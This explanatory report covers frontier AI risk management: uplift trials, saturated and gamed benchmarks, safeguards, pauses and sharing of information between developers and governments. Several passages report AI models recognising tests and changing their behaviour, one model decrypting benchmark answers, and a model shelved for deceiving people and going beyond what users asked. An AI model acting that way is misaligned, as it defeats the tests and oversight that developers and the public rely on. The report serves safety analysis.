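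This result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into a single project, and it did not study experts. The researchers advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

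The trial result is even weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, 56 of the participants with AI had appeared to choose the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. Some of the others might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. But the models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If bad advice caused many of the failures, more novices would succeed with better models, even without more practical skill.

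Even 2025 models helped a great deal with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial shows why a written answer should not be treated as equivalent to a completed experiment.

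The laboratory trial was still valuable because its result surprised people. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A developer that collects forecasts like this before a trial will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

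Trials are slow, however, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to validate the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. The proposal applies only where developers can tighten safeguards after release, so it does not suit open-weight models. A repeat is already under way. MATS's *Active Site*, a page on the organisation that ran the trial, mentions data from a new novice study in 2026. Until those results appear, developers should treat the effect of current models on novices as unknown rather than small.

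### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. New models then barely improve on it, even when they do much better on other tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

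An average score can hide a large improvement on hard tasks. Suppose a test has 85 easy tasks and 15 hard ones. A model and its successor both solve all the easy tasks, but the first solves 3 hard ones and the successor solves 12. The overall score rises only from 88 to 97, although the successor solves four times as many of the hard tasks, which are the ones that matter. Developers should therefore report results on hard tasks separately.

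Saturation also removes a common argument for safety. When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, developers could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial illustrates, but it makes serious risk harder to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

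### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Evaluators often give a model less computing power or poorer tools than its eventual users will have, so its score rises when another team tries harder. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most from the models.

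Whether this is a fault depends on the threat model. If the actor is an untrained novice, clumsy use of AI is part of what the trial should measure. But people learn, and somebody may build a tool that does the prompting for them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, which a better interface could quickly change. A developer should therefore measure both what typical users achieve and what skilled users can do with the model. To measure the second, evaluators can keep adding attempts and better tools until the score stops rising. If they run out of money before then, the score is only a lower bound on what skilled users could achieve.

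### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning.

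The effect varies a lot between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which two Anthropic models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which the effect differed in both size and direction, and a study of open-weight models that found at most small effects.

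The distortion also depends on how often a model suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. If those rates held, a model that was suspicious in a fifth of episodes would have a measured rate of 36%, close to the 39% it would show without suspicion. If it was suspicious in four-fifths, the measured rate would be 27%, nearly a third lower than the rate without suspicion.

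Models are showing awareness of being tested more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed awareness of a test shaping one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the results for the effect of awareness.

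A model that recognises a test can also get an inflated capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Evaluators can sometimes spot recognition in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and publish the difference in results. This difference will understate the effect of recognition if the model can still tell that the version without clues is a test.

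### Tests that no longer match the threat

A test can be difficult, well run and unrecognised by the model as a test, and still measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI, a research group, compared three biology benchmarks and judged the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk than the other two, because it targets the practical know-how involved in producing a pathogen. Of the other two, one covers general laboratory research and the other asks textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge. A developer that relied on the textbook-style questions could measure a model's knowledge very accurately but learn little about whether anyone could use that knowledge.

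A test that matches a threat well can also become a worse match over time. In the extortion example, the gang might switch from email to telephone calls with a cloned voice. The email test would still give accurate results, but for a method the gang no longer used. New tools can also weaken the match, since other companies may take months to build products that make a model more useful to a novice.

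The usual sign of a mismatch is that test scores rise for a year with no increase in the harm they are supposed to predict, or that victims report harm from models that scored well below the threshold. Neither pattern is conclusive, because harm may go unreported and a low score may come from weak elicitation. But either is a good reason to return to the list of steps and ask people who deal with attackers, such as police and fraud investigators, whether the marked step is still the one holding attackers back.

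## Choosing a response and testing that it works

A developer that waits for test results before deciding how to respond will usually be deciding as a launch date approaches. Most safety frameworks aim to settle the response earlier through if-then commitments. If a model reaches a threshold, a named response must be in place before the next step, whether that is further training, internal use, or release.

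### What an if-then commitment needs

In the ransomware example, the developer could commit that if the model produces working attacks on 10 or more of the 40 flaws, no customer will use it until a filter is running that a red team can beat in at most 3 of 100 tries. This commitment includes a test with a score, a response with a standard, and the step that has to wait for the response. Without the standard, the developer could comply by running a useless filter, and without the step, it could release the model months before the filter.

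The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' frameworks and found that they typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. If a model crosses it, the second threshold limits the risk that may remain after safeguards are applied. This second threshold is worded much more loosely. OpenAI assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Two honest reviewers could read the same red-team result and disagree about whether it is sufficient. With a numerical standard of the kind that Campos and colleagues propose, they could at least identify what they disagree about.

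The commitment also needs a rule for unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra and was pausing work as a result, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. This trigger is stricter than requiring proof of the capability. If a model fails at an attack in all 30 trials, nobody has demonstrated the capability, but the result is still compatible with a success rate of almost 10%. To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 60 failures in a row. A developer that adopts the stricter trigger should state the success rate it wants to rule out and the confidence it requires, because no finite number of tests can rule out every nonzero rate.

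### The range of responses

| Response | Threat it suits | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing training data | Misuse that depends on specialist knowledge, especially with open-weight models | Defenders and researchers lose the same skills |
| Refusal training | Misuse by people who ask openly and give up easily | The model turns away some legitimate users |
| Monitoring | Repeated misuse, and unauthorised actions by the model itself | Computing power, staff to review alarms, loss of privacy |
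| Account checks | Requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another | Delay, and the exclusion of people without credentials |
| Security of model weights | Theft by criminals or states | Slower research, because staff lose easy access |
| Staged access for trusted partners | Capabilities that defenders can use before attackers have them | Lost sales, and an advantage for well-connected organisations |
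| Withholding the model | Faults that no available safeguard can contain | The money spent on training, and everything useful the model would have done |
| Pausing development | Dangers that arise during training or internal use | Idle staff and computers, and lost ground to rivals |

A response is useful only if it interrupts one of the steps listed in the threat model. Account checks can stop a gang that signs up as a customer, but not one that steals the weights (the trained parameters), and they don't help if the danger is the model's own behaviour. Securing the weights also protects the other safeguards, because a thief can run a stolen model without monitoring.

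*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* groups responses by whether they act on the data, the model, the system built around it, or the wider ecosystem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the system built around the model, and anyone with the weights can train refusals away. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An open-weight developer's remaining options are to change the training data or not publish the weights.

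Different responses also apply at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prescribes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model; and protection against large-scale misuse after release. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning.

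Developers usually combine several responses, and they can easily overestimate the combined effect. Suppose refusals stop 90 of 100 harmful requests and a monitor, tested alone, catches 90% of harmful requests. If the two fail independently, one of the remaining ten requests gets through, but if the wording that gets a request past the model also gets it past the monitor, all ten could. Red teams should therefore attack the safeguards together, as a real attacker would have to.

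### Testing a response

The most informative test of a safeguard is to run the same tasks with it and without it. Comparing the new model with the previous one can't replace this test, because the two models differ in many other ways. The developer also has to run enough trials. In the ransomware example, the red team beat the filter twice in 100 tries, within the limit of three. But a filter that fails 5% of the time would still pass that test about one time in four. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%, the developer would need no failures in 100 tries, or at most three in 300.

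The developer should also measure the burden on legitimate users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attempts at serious crime. A monitor that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests will flag 95 attempts and about 100,000 legitimate requests. That is too many for a team to read, so the developer needs a second, more careful check on flagged requests, or has to look for patterns across a whole account. Either of those can also fail, so the test has to cover every step until someone blocks the account.

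Outsiders should then attack the safeguard, since the people who built it tend to try the attacks they had in mind when building it. The testers need enough time, and they need to know what a persistent attacker could learn about the defences over several months. OpenAI used internal and external testers to look for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) in GPT-6 Astra, and fixed the ones they found. It reports that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sequences of actions. After a fix, the next round should use new attacks and preferably new people, because repeating the old attacks only shows that the developer has fixed the weaknesses it knew about.

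The residual risk is whatever the testers could still do, and a named person has to accept it. A usable record for the ransomware example might read: "An attacker who splits a request between accounts can probably still obtain attack code. We have not measured how often this works. The head of security accepted this risk on 3 March, until 3 June. We will reopen the decision if a case is confirmed." The second sentence is the most useful because measuring how often the attack works becomes the first task of the next round. The person who accepts the risk should not be the manager responsible for the launch.

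### Removing the training data: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot ran a with-and-without test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, which it released through its own service in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

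It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. To solve a task, a version had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

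So the measure worked, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over K3. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released version would succeed about 43% of the time per attempt, against 54% without the cuts, and an attacker could make up the difference by trying five times instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so extra attempts would probably help less than this. An attacker could also train the downloaded model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

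Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company does not want its open-weight releases to advance the frontier of hacking ability. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they could not already download. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

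The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice behind this argument, which is whether to judge a model against a fixed standard of risk or by how much it adds to existing risk. A fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. Judging by added risk allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases accumulate into a large one. Moonshot's principle is vulnerable to this because the level it permits rises whenever someone else releases a stronger model. Under a fixed limit of 50% on Moonshot's test, for example, K3.1 Pro would have failed by a wide margin, with or without the cuts. A developer could reasonably use added risk to decide between two safeguards, but it also needs a fixed limit.

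The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range. These tests are a better measure of the residual risk than Moonshot's own score, but the results came out in December, about a month after the weights. With K3, AISI and its American counterpart had issued a preliminary assessment while the weights were still unreleased. An outside test is far more useful at that stage because it can still change the decision to publish the weights.

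Moonshot's experiment should also change its threat model. Removing the obvious hacking material left most of the hacking skill in place, so much of that skill probably comes from general coding ability. The next model will be better at coding, so the same response will probably achieve less.

### Staged access: Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's cyber capabilities. Outside tests by AISI supported this concern. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in performance it had seen on long offensive tasks in its cyber ranges.

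Staged access suits the threat of AI-assisted hacking because software maintainers can use a model to find the same flaws an attacker would. If maintainers get access first, they can repair those flaws before anyone exploits them. This works much less well in biology, because learning about a pathogen early does not let anyone make the whole population immune to it.

The head start ends when someone else offers the same capability without restrictions. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier on offensive cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The match between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 fits that estimate, since Moonshot published its weights in November, about five months after June.

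Suppose trusted partners find 600 serious flaws on the first day, and maintainers can repair 100 a month. Repairing them all takes six months, so a seven-month gap is long enough, but a four-month gap leaves 200 flaws open. A repair also protects only the people who install it. The developer can test this response by tracking whether repairs and installations are on schedule. If they fall behind, it can recruit more partners or pay for more maintainers. Someone also has to choose the partners, and those left out may include the small organisations with old software that Moonshot had in mind.

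### Pausing and withholding: OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI used two of the more expensive responses within two months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. It also cited a security incident during a model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring.

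A pause suited this threat because a model that is good at hacking and acts without authorisation can cause harm from inside the company, without any customer's involvement. Account checks and delayed release do nothing to prevent that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before the pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The pause probably lost only a modest amount of progress. At the current pace, rivals gain only about 9% in two weeks, which is well within the error of most capability measurements. A longer pause would lose more, and a developer should end any pause when the new controls pass a test, not after a set number of days.

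Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The two faults are worse together because a model that oversteps its instructions and deceives people about it is hard to catch.

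OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. If that is typical, withholding a model delays a developer by weeks rather than years, at least when the developer can fix the fault. But a developer that adjusts its models until one passes may end up with a model that has learned to pass the tests and still has the fault. The developer should therefore test the successor partly with alignment tests it didn't use during the repair.

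Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This argument is strong because the public bears much of the residual risk and the company loses money by being careful. But governments still see little of the evidence such a decision depends on, and an official who knew only what the company chose to show would add little. As a modest first step, the developer could give an outside body the pass mark before the test and the score afterwards. That body could then say publicly if a model was released below the mark, even if it had no power to stop the release.

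### The dispute over Anthropic's biology threshold

Both OpenAI decisions followed results that looked bad. Reassuring results are harder to interpret. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

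There is good reason for the doubt, because evaluators can check whether a model knows a published method, but nobody can safely check whether a novel weapon would work. Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes, such as difficult research problems in harmless biology. A model might improve at the dangerous task before it improves at the substitute, or improve at both within a single release. Sudden gains do happen, as AISI saw with cyber capabilities in spring 2026. Existing safeguards may not help much either, because a filter built to recognise known pathogens could miss a conversation about something new.

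In Anthropic's favour, a threshold test is useful even if it can't predict a step change, as long as it detects one before anyone can misuse the model. If the company tests every model before wider use and the substitutes are good enough, a sudden jump will show up in that model's scores. Evaluators can already look for evidence that the substitutes are good enough by running the current tests on a series of older models and seeing whether the scores rose when expert biologists began to find the models more useful. If the next model scores far above or below what the evaluators predicted, the margin below the threshold should be wider.

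Mowshowitz's doubt matters most for the response lag. A developer that sees a threshold coming can build the safeguard before reaching it, but a sudden jump in capability leaves the developer with a finished model and no safeguard. If the safeguard takes two months to build, the developer has to hold the model back for two months, while rivals' models improve about 1.5-fold at the current pace. A developer that doesn't expect to tolerate such a delay should build the safeguards for the higher threshold while its models are still below it.

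## Sharing information between developers and governments

Whether a developer should build costly safeguards before it needs them depends partly on how many people are trying to cause the harm they would prevent, which capability tests don't measure. Police and intelligence agencies may know how many there are, but they see little of the testing. Evaluators who test several developers' models can tell which one an attacker would choose, and victims know which attacks worked. If these groups don't share what they know, they can all misjudge the risk even when each does its job well.

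### Why separate estimates fail

Suppose several criminal groups want to shut down a city's water supply, and each lacks one skill, such as writing the code that takes over the pumps. A group that gets the code from an AI model succeeds, and the others fail. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

risk = attempts per year × chance that the model supplies the missing step

The developer has tested its model and knows the chance is 0.2, but it can only guess that there are between 0.1 and 10 attempts a year. The government has watched the groups and knows there are 4 attempts a year. It hasn't tested the model, so it puts the chance anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5.

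| | Attempts per year | Chance that the model supplies the step | Successful attacks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer alone | 0.1 to 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 2 |
| Government alone | 4 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.04 to 2 |
| Both together | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If stronger safeguards are due at 0.5 successful attacks a year, neither side can tell whether to act, because both ranges run from far below that threshold to well above it. If pressed for a single figure, the developer might assume one attempt a year, which is ten times its lowest guess and a tenth of its highest, and estimate 0.2 successful attacks a year. The same method gives the government a chance of about 0.07 that an attempt succeeds, and so an estimate of 0.28 successful attacks a year. Both would decide against the safeguards, although the true figure is 0.8 and the chance of at least one successful attack within the year is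 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

Exchanging these conclusions would hardly help, because the two ranges overlap from 0.04 to 2, so the two sides have to exchange the inputs, 4 and 0.2. For the same reason, a developer that publishes only a rating such as "medium" or "high" gives a government very little to combine with what it already knows.

Real inputs would be less certain than this, and multiplying them makes sense only if they describe the same people and the same step. If the developer got its 0.2 by testing novices and the four groups employ engineers, the result could be badly wrong. So the developer and the government need to compare threat models as well as numbers.

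An evaluator could add that a rival's model has a 0.35 chance of supplying the missing step. Groups that are free to choose would use that model, raising the risk to 1.4. The first developer's safeguards would do little to reduce it. Water companies could then check the estimate against events. If three of four attacks succeeded in a year, the chance was probably higher than 0.2, because at 0.2 a result that bad would occur less than 3% of the time.

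### How quickly the information ages

The developer's figure of 0.2 applies to one model on one date. Capabilities are doubling in under four months, so a government that receives the figure six months late may be using the score of a model that attackers have already replaced. The number of attempts also changes as police arrest some groups and others form.

Developers can also use each other's discoveries to anticipate what they will probably encounter themselves. Moonshot's experience with removing hacking material, for example, is useful to any developer considering the same measure. Governments can treat such findings as forecasts. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking. If that is right, a developer that tells officials about a new capability three months before release gives them seven to ten months to prepare before anyone can download a model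 with a similar capability.

Evidence is usually published too late for this. The results of the novice biology trial, for example, came out in February 2026, about half a year after the laboratory work. A private briefing could have given officials the results months earlier.

Early findings are also more likely to be wrong, and an official who acts on a mistaken one may ignore the next. To reduce this problem, a developer can send a short notice within days, explaining what its staff saw and what they haven't checked. It can then follow up with the full analysis. The recipient should record which version it acted on, so that it can reconsider if the findings change.

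### What to share, with whom and when

| Information | Example | Who should get it first | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability findings | An unreleased model writes working attacks for 14 of 40 software flaws | Government evaluators and security agencies | When staff start using the model |
| Threat intelligence | A gang is looking for someone to write attack code | Developers whose models the gang could use | As soon as the agency can describe it without exposing a source |
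| Vulnerabilities | A form of words gets almost any request past a model's refusals | Whoever can repair the flaw | At once, with wider publication after the repair |
| Safeguard failures | Attackers split a request between accounts and get past the filter | Developers with similar filters, and the evaluators who tested them | Within days, even if no repair exists |

"Vulnerability" can also mean a flaw that an AI model has found in ordinary software. The software's maintainers need to hear about such flaws, and a US federal clearinghouse is meant to help with this.

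Information should go to someone who can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a vague mandate can leave participants with a mass of material and no context, and can also keep a particular item from the person who most needs it because nobody has the job of receiving it. A developer and an agency can avoid much of this by naming a contact for each row of the table and agreeing on what that person may do without asking permission.

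The Forum also distinguishes ongoing information sharing from incident reporting. Participants in an exchange share information with one another and rely on trust, while incident reports go to an authority, often because the law requires them. If joining an exchange could trigger a duty to report, companies will limit what they share there.

In the ransomware example, a useful notice from the developer might read: "Our next model wrote working attacks for 14 of 40 recent flaws. Our last model managed 5. Staff have had access since Monday, and we plan to release it in eight weeks." The agency could reply: "We know of four groups that would use this. None can currently write its own attacks, and two target hospitals." Together, these messages contain enough information to change a launch plan without revealing how the developer trained the model or how the agency found the groups.

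### Government testing agreements

The main American channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

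Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before release and assess them again afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models not yet released. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do when safeguards don't block it. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

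In the water-supply example, this would let the government measure the 0.2 itself and share the result with people who may know about the 4 attempts. The benefit to developers is less clear. NIST mentions feedback and "voluntary product improvements", which would help a company repair its model, but not telling companies who is planning an attack.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and weapons expertise among the things no private company can replicate, and calls on the government to make security agencies' staff and data available to CAISI immediately. That request suggests that in June, CAISI still lacked much of what other agencies knew. OpenAI also argues that tests tied to a release may show officials too little of how capabilities develop. It proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover highly capable models in internal use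 and report their findings to CAISI. This is a good proposal, since internal use often starts well before release.

CAISI may struggle to do even its present work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about five times the cost of the novice biology trial. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. In either case, developers without an agreement and the people at risk learn nothing from tests whose results the centre does not publish.

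The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement with developers, and has about eight times CAISI's budget. OpenAI names it as a partner. AISI had to test both open and closed models to estimate the gap between them. It still publishes results, so a small company or another government can use them without its own agreement.

### The exchange between companies

Developers share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build a channel for doing so. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the agreement would cover. A government that wants a similar channel ready for the next generation of models should probably start from an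 existing agreement.

The exchange covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A recipient may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, not simply to build a better product. For example, it could train its model to resist a rival's jailbreak or add the jailbreak to its red team's tests.

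In its February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. That is encouraging but hard for outsiders to assess. Without revealing any jailbreaks, the Forum could publish the number of items shared, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and how often a recipient changed something as a result.

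Developers mainly use the exchange to share what they know about their models. Its definition of threats fits a gang trying to steal a model better than a gang that opens an account and pays for access. Governments are not yet full participants, but the Forum says it is exploring information sharing with them. It also plans to bring in other frontier companies.

Both channels also leave out some developers. In June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six member companies. xAI has a CAISI agreement but isn't one of the six, while Amazon and Meta are members but were not among the five developers in CAISI's announcements. Neither group includes Moonshot or DeepSeek, so a warning sent through both channels would not reach them.

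### Trade secrets and liability

A capability finding can reveal a training method or a product that rivals don't know about. The usual remedy is to share the result and withhold the method. A rival can prepare for a model that writes 14 working attacks without knowing how the developer trained it. When the details matter, an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can examine the model and pass on only the conclusion. Limits on use, like those in the Forum's agreement, also help, though a company would struggle to prove that a rival had broken them.

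Liability is harder to deal with. If a developer tells an agency in a letter that attackers can get past the developer's filter, a victim's lawyer may later use that letter to show that the company knew about the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties or lawsuits. A law could reduce this fear by preventing courts and regulators from using the letter itself as evidence against the developer.

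The protection should cover only the act of sharing information. Suppose a developer tells an agency that its filter fails, then releases the model a month later without fixing it. If the disclosure also protected the release, a company could escape responsibility for a known danger by reporting it first. Anyone harmed should still be able to sue over the release and demand the company's test records. OpenAI's June proposals likewise reject "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm.

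### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, and a court may treat an exchange of plans as evidence of such an agreement. Two developers that share a jailbreak and then fix their own filters are still competing, but if they agree to delay their next models, they have given up some competition, even if they have a good reason.

Most of the American dispute in autumn 2026 concerns agreements of that sort. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption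 to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to pass one through Congress. The Trump administration was unsympathetic and called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

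This dispute can also discourage ordinary sharing. Even a company that wins a lawsuit over a shared jailbreak may spend two years fighting it, so a cautious lawyer will advise saying less. Evaluators have reason to be careful too. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC would soon demand information from both developers and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in an investigation it had opened earlier in the year.

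Lawyers disagree about whether sharing needs new legislation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether current principles suffice even for a coordinated slowdown.

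A narrow exemption looks like the best answer for information sharing alone. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provided one for technical signs of cyberattacks and for defences against them. A similar law for AI could cover the four kinds of information in the table above and exclude prices, release dates and any promise to slow down. Companies can argue for an agreed slowdown separately, because if both requests were in one bill, disagreement over the slowdown could block the much less controversial permission to share jailbreaks.

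### Classified and dangerous information

An agency usually can't show secret intelligence to a developer's staff, and explaining how it knows about a group might expose an informant. Security clearances for a few people at each developer solve part of the problem, but those people can't explain to their colleagues why a safeguard has to change. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report that leaves out the sources, and that version may be all a developer needs. In the water-supply example, the agency could say only that it expects between three and six attempts a year. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.6 to 1.2 successful attacks a year, and that whole range is above the threshold of 0.5.

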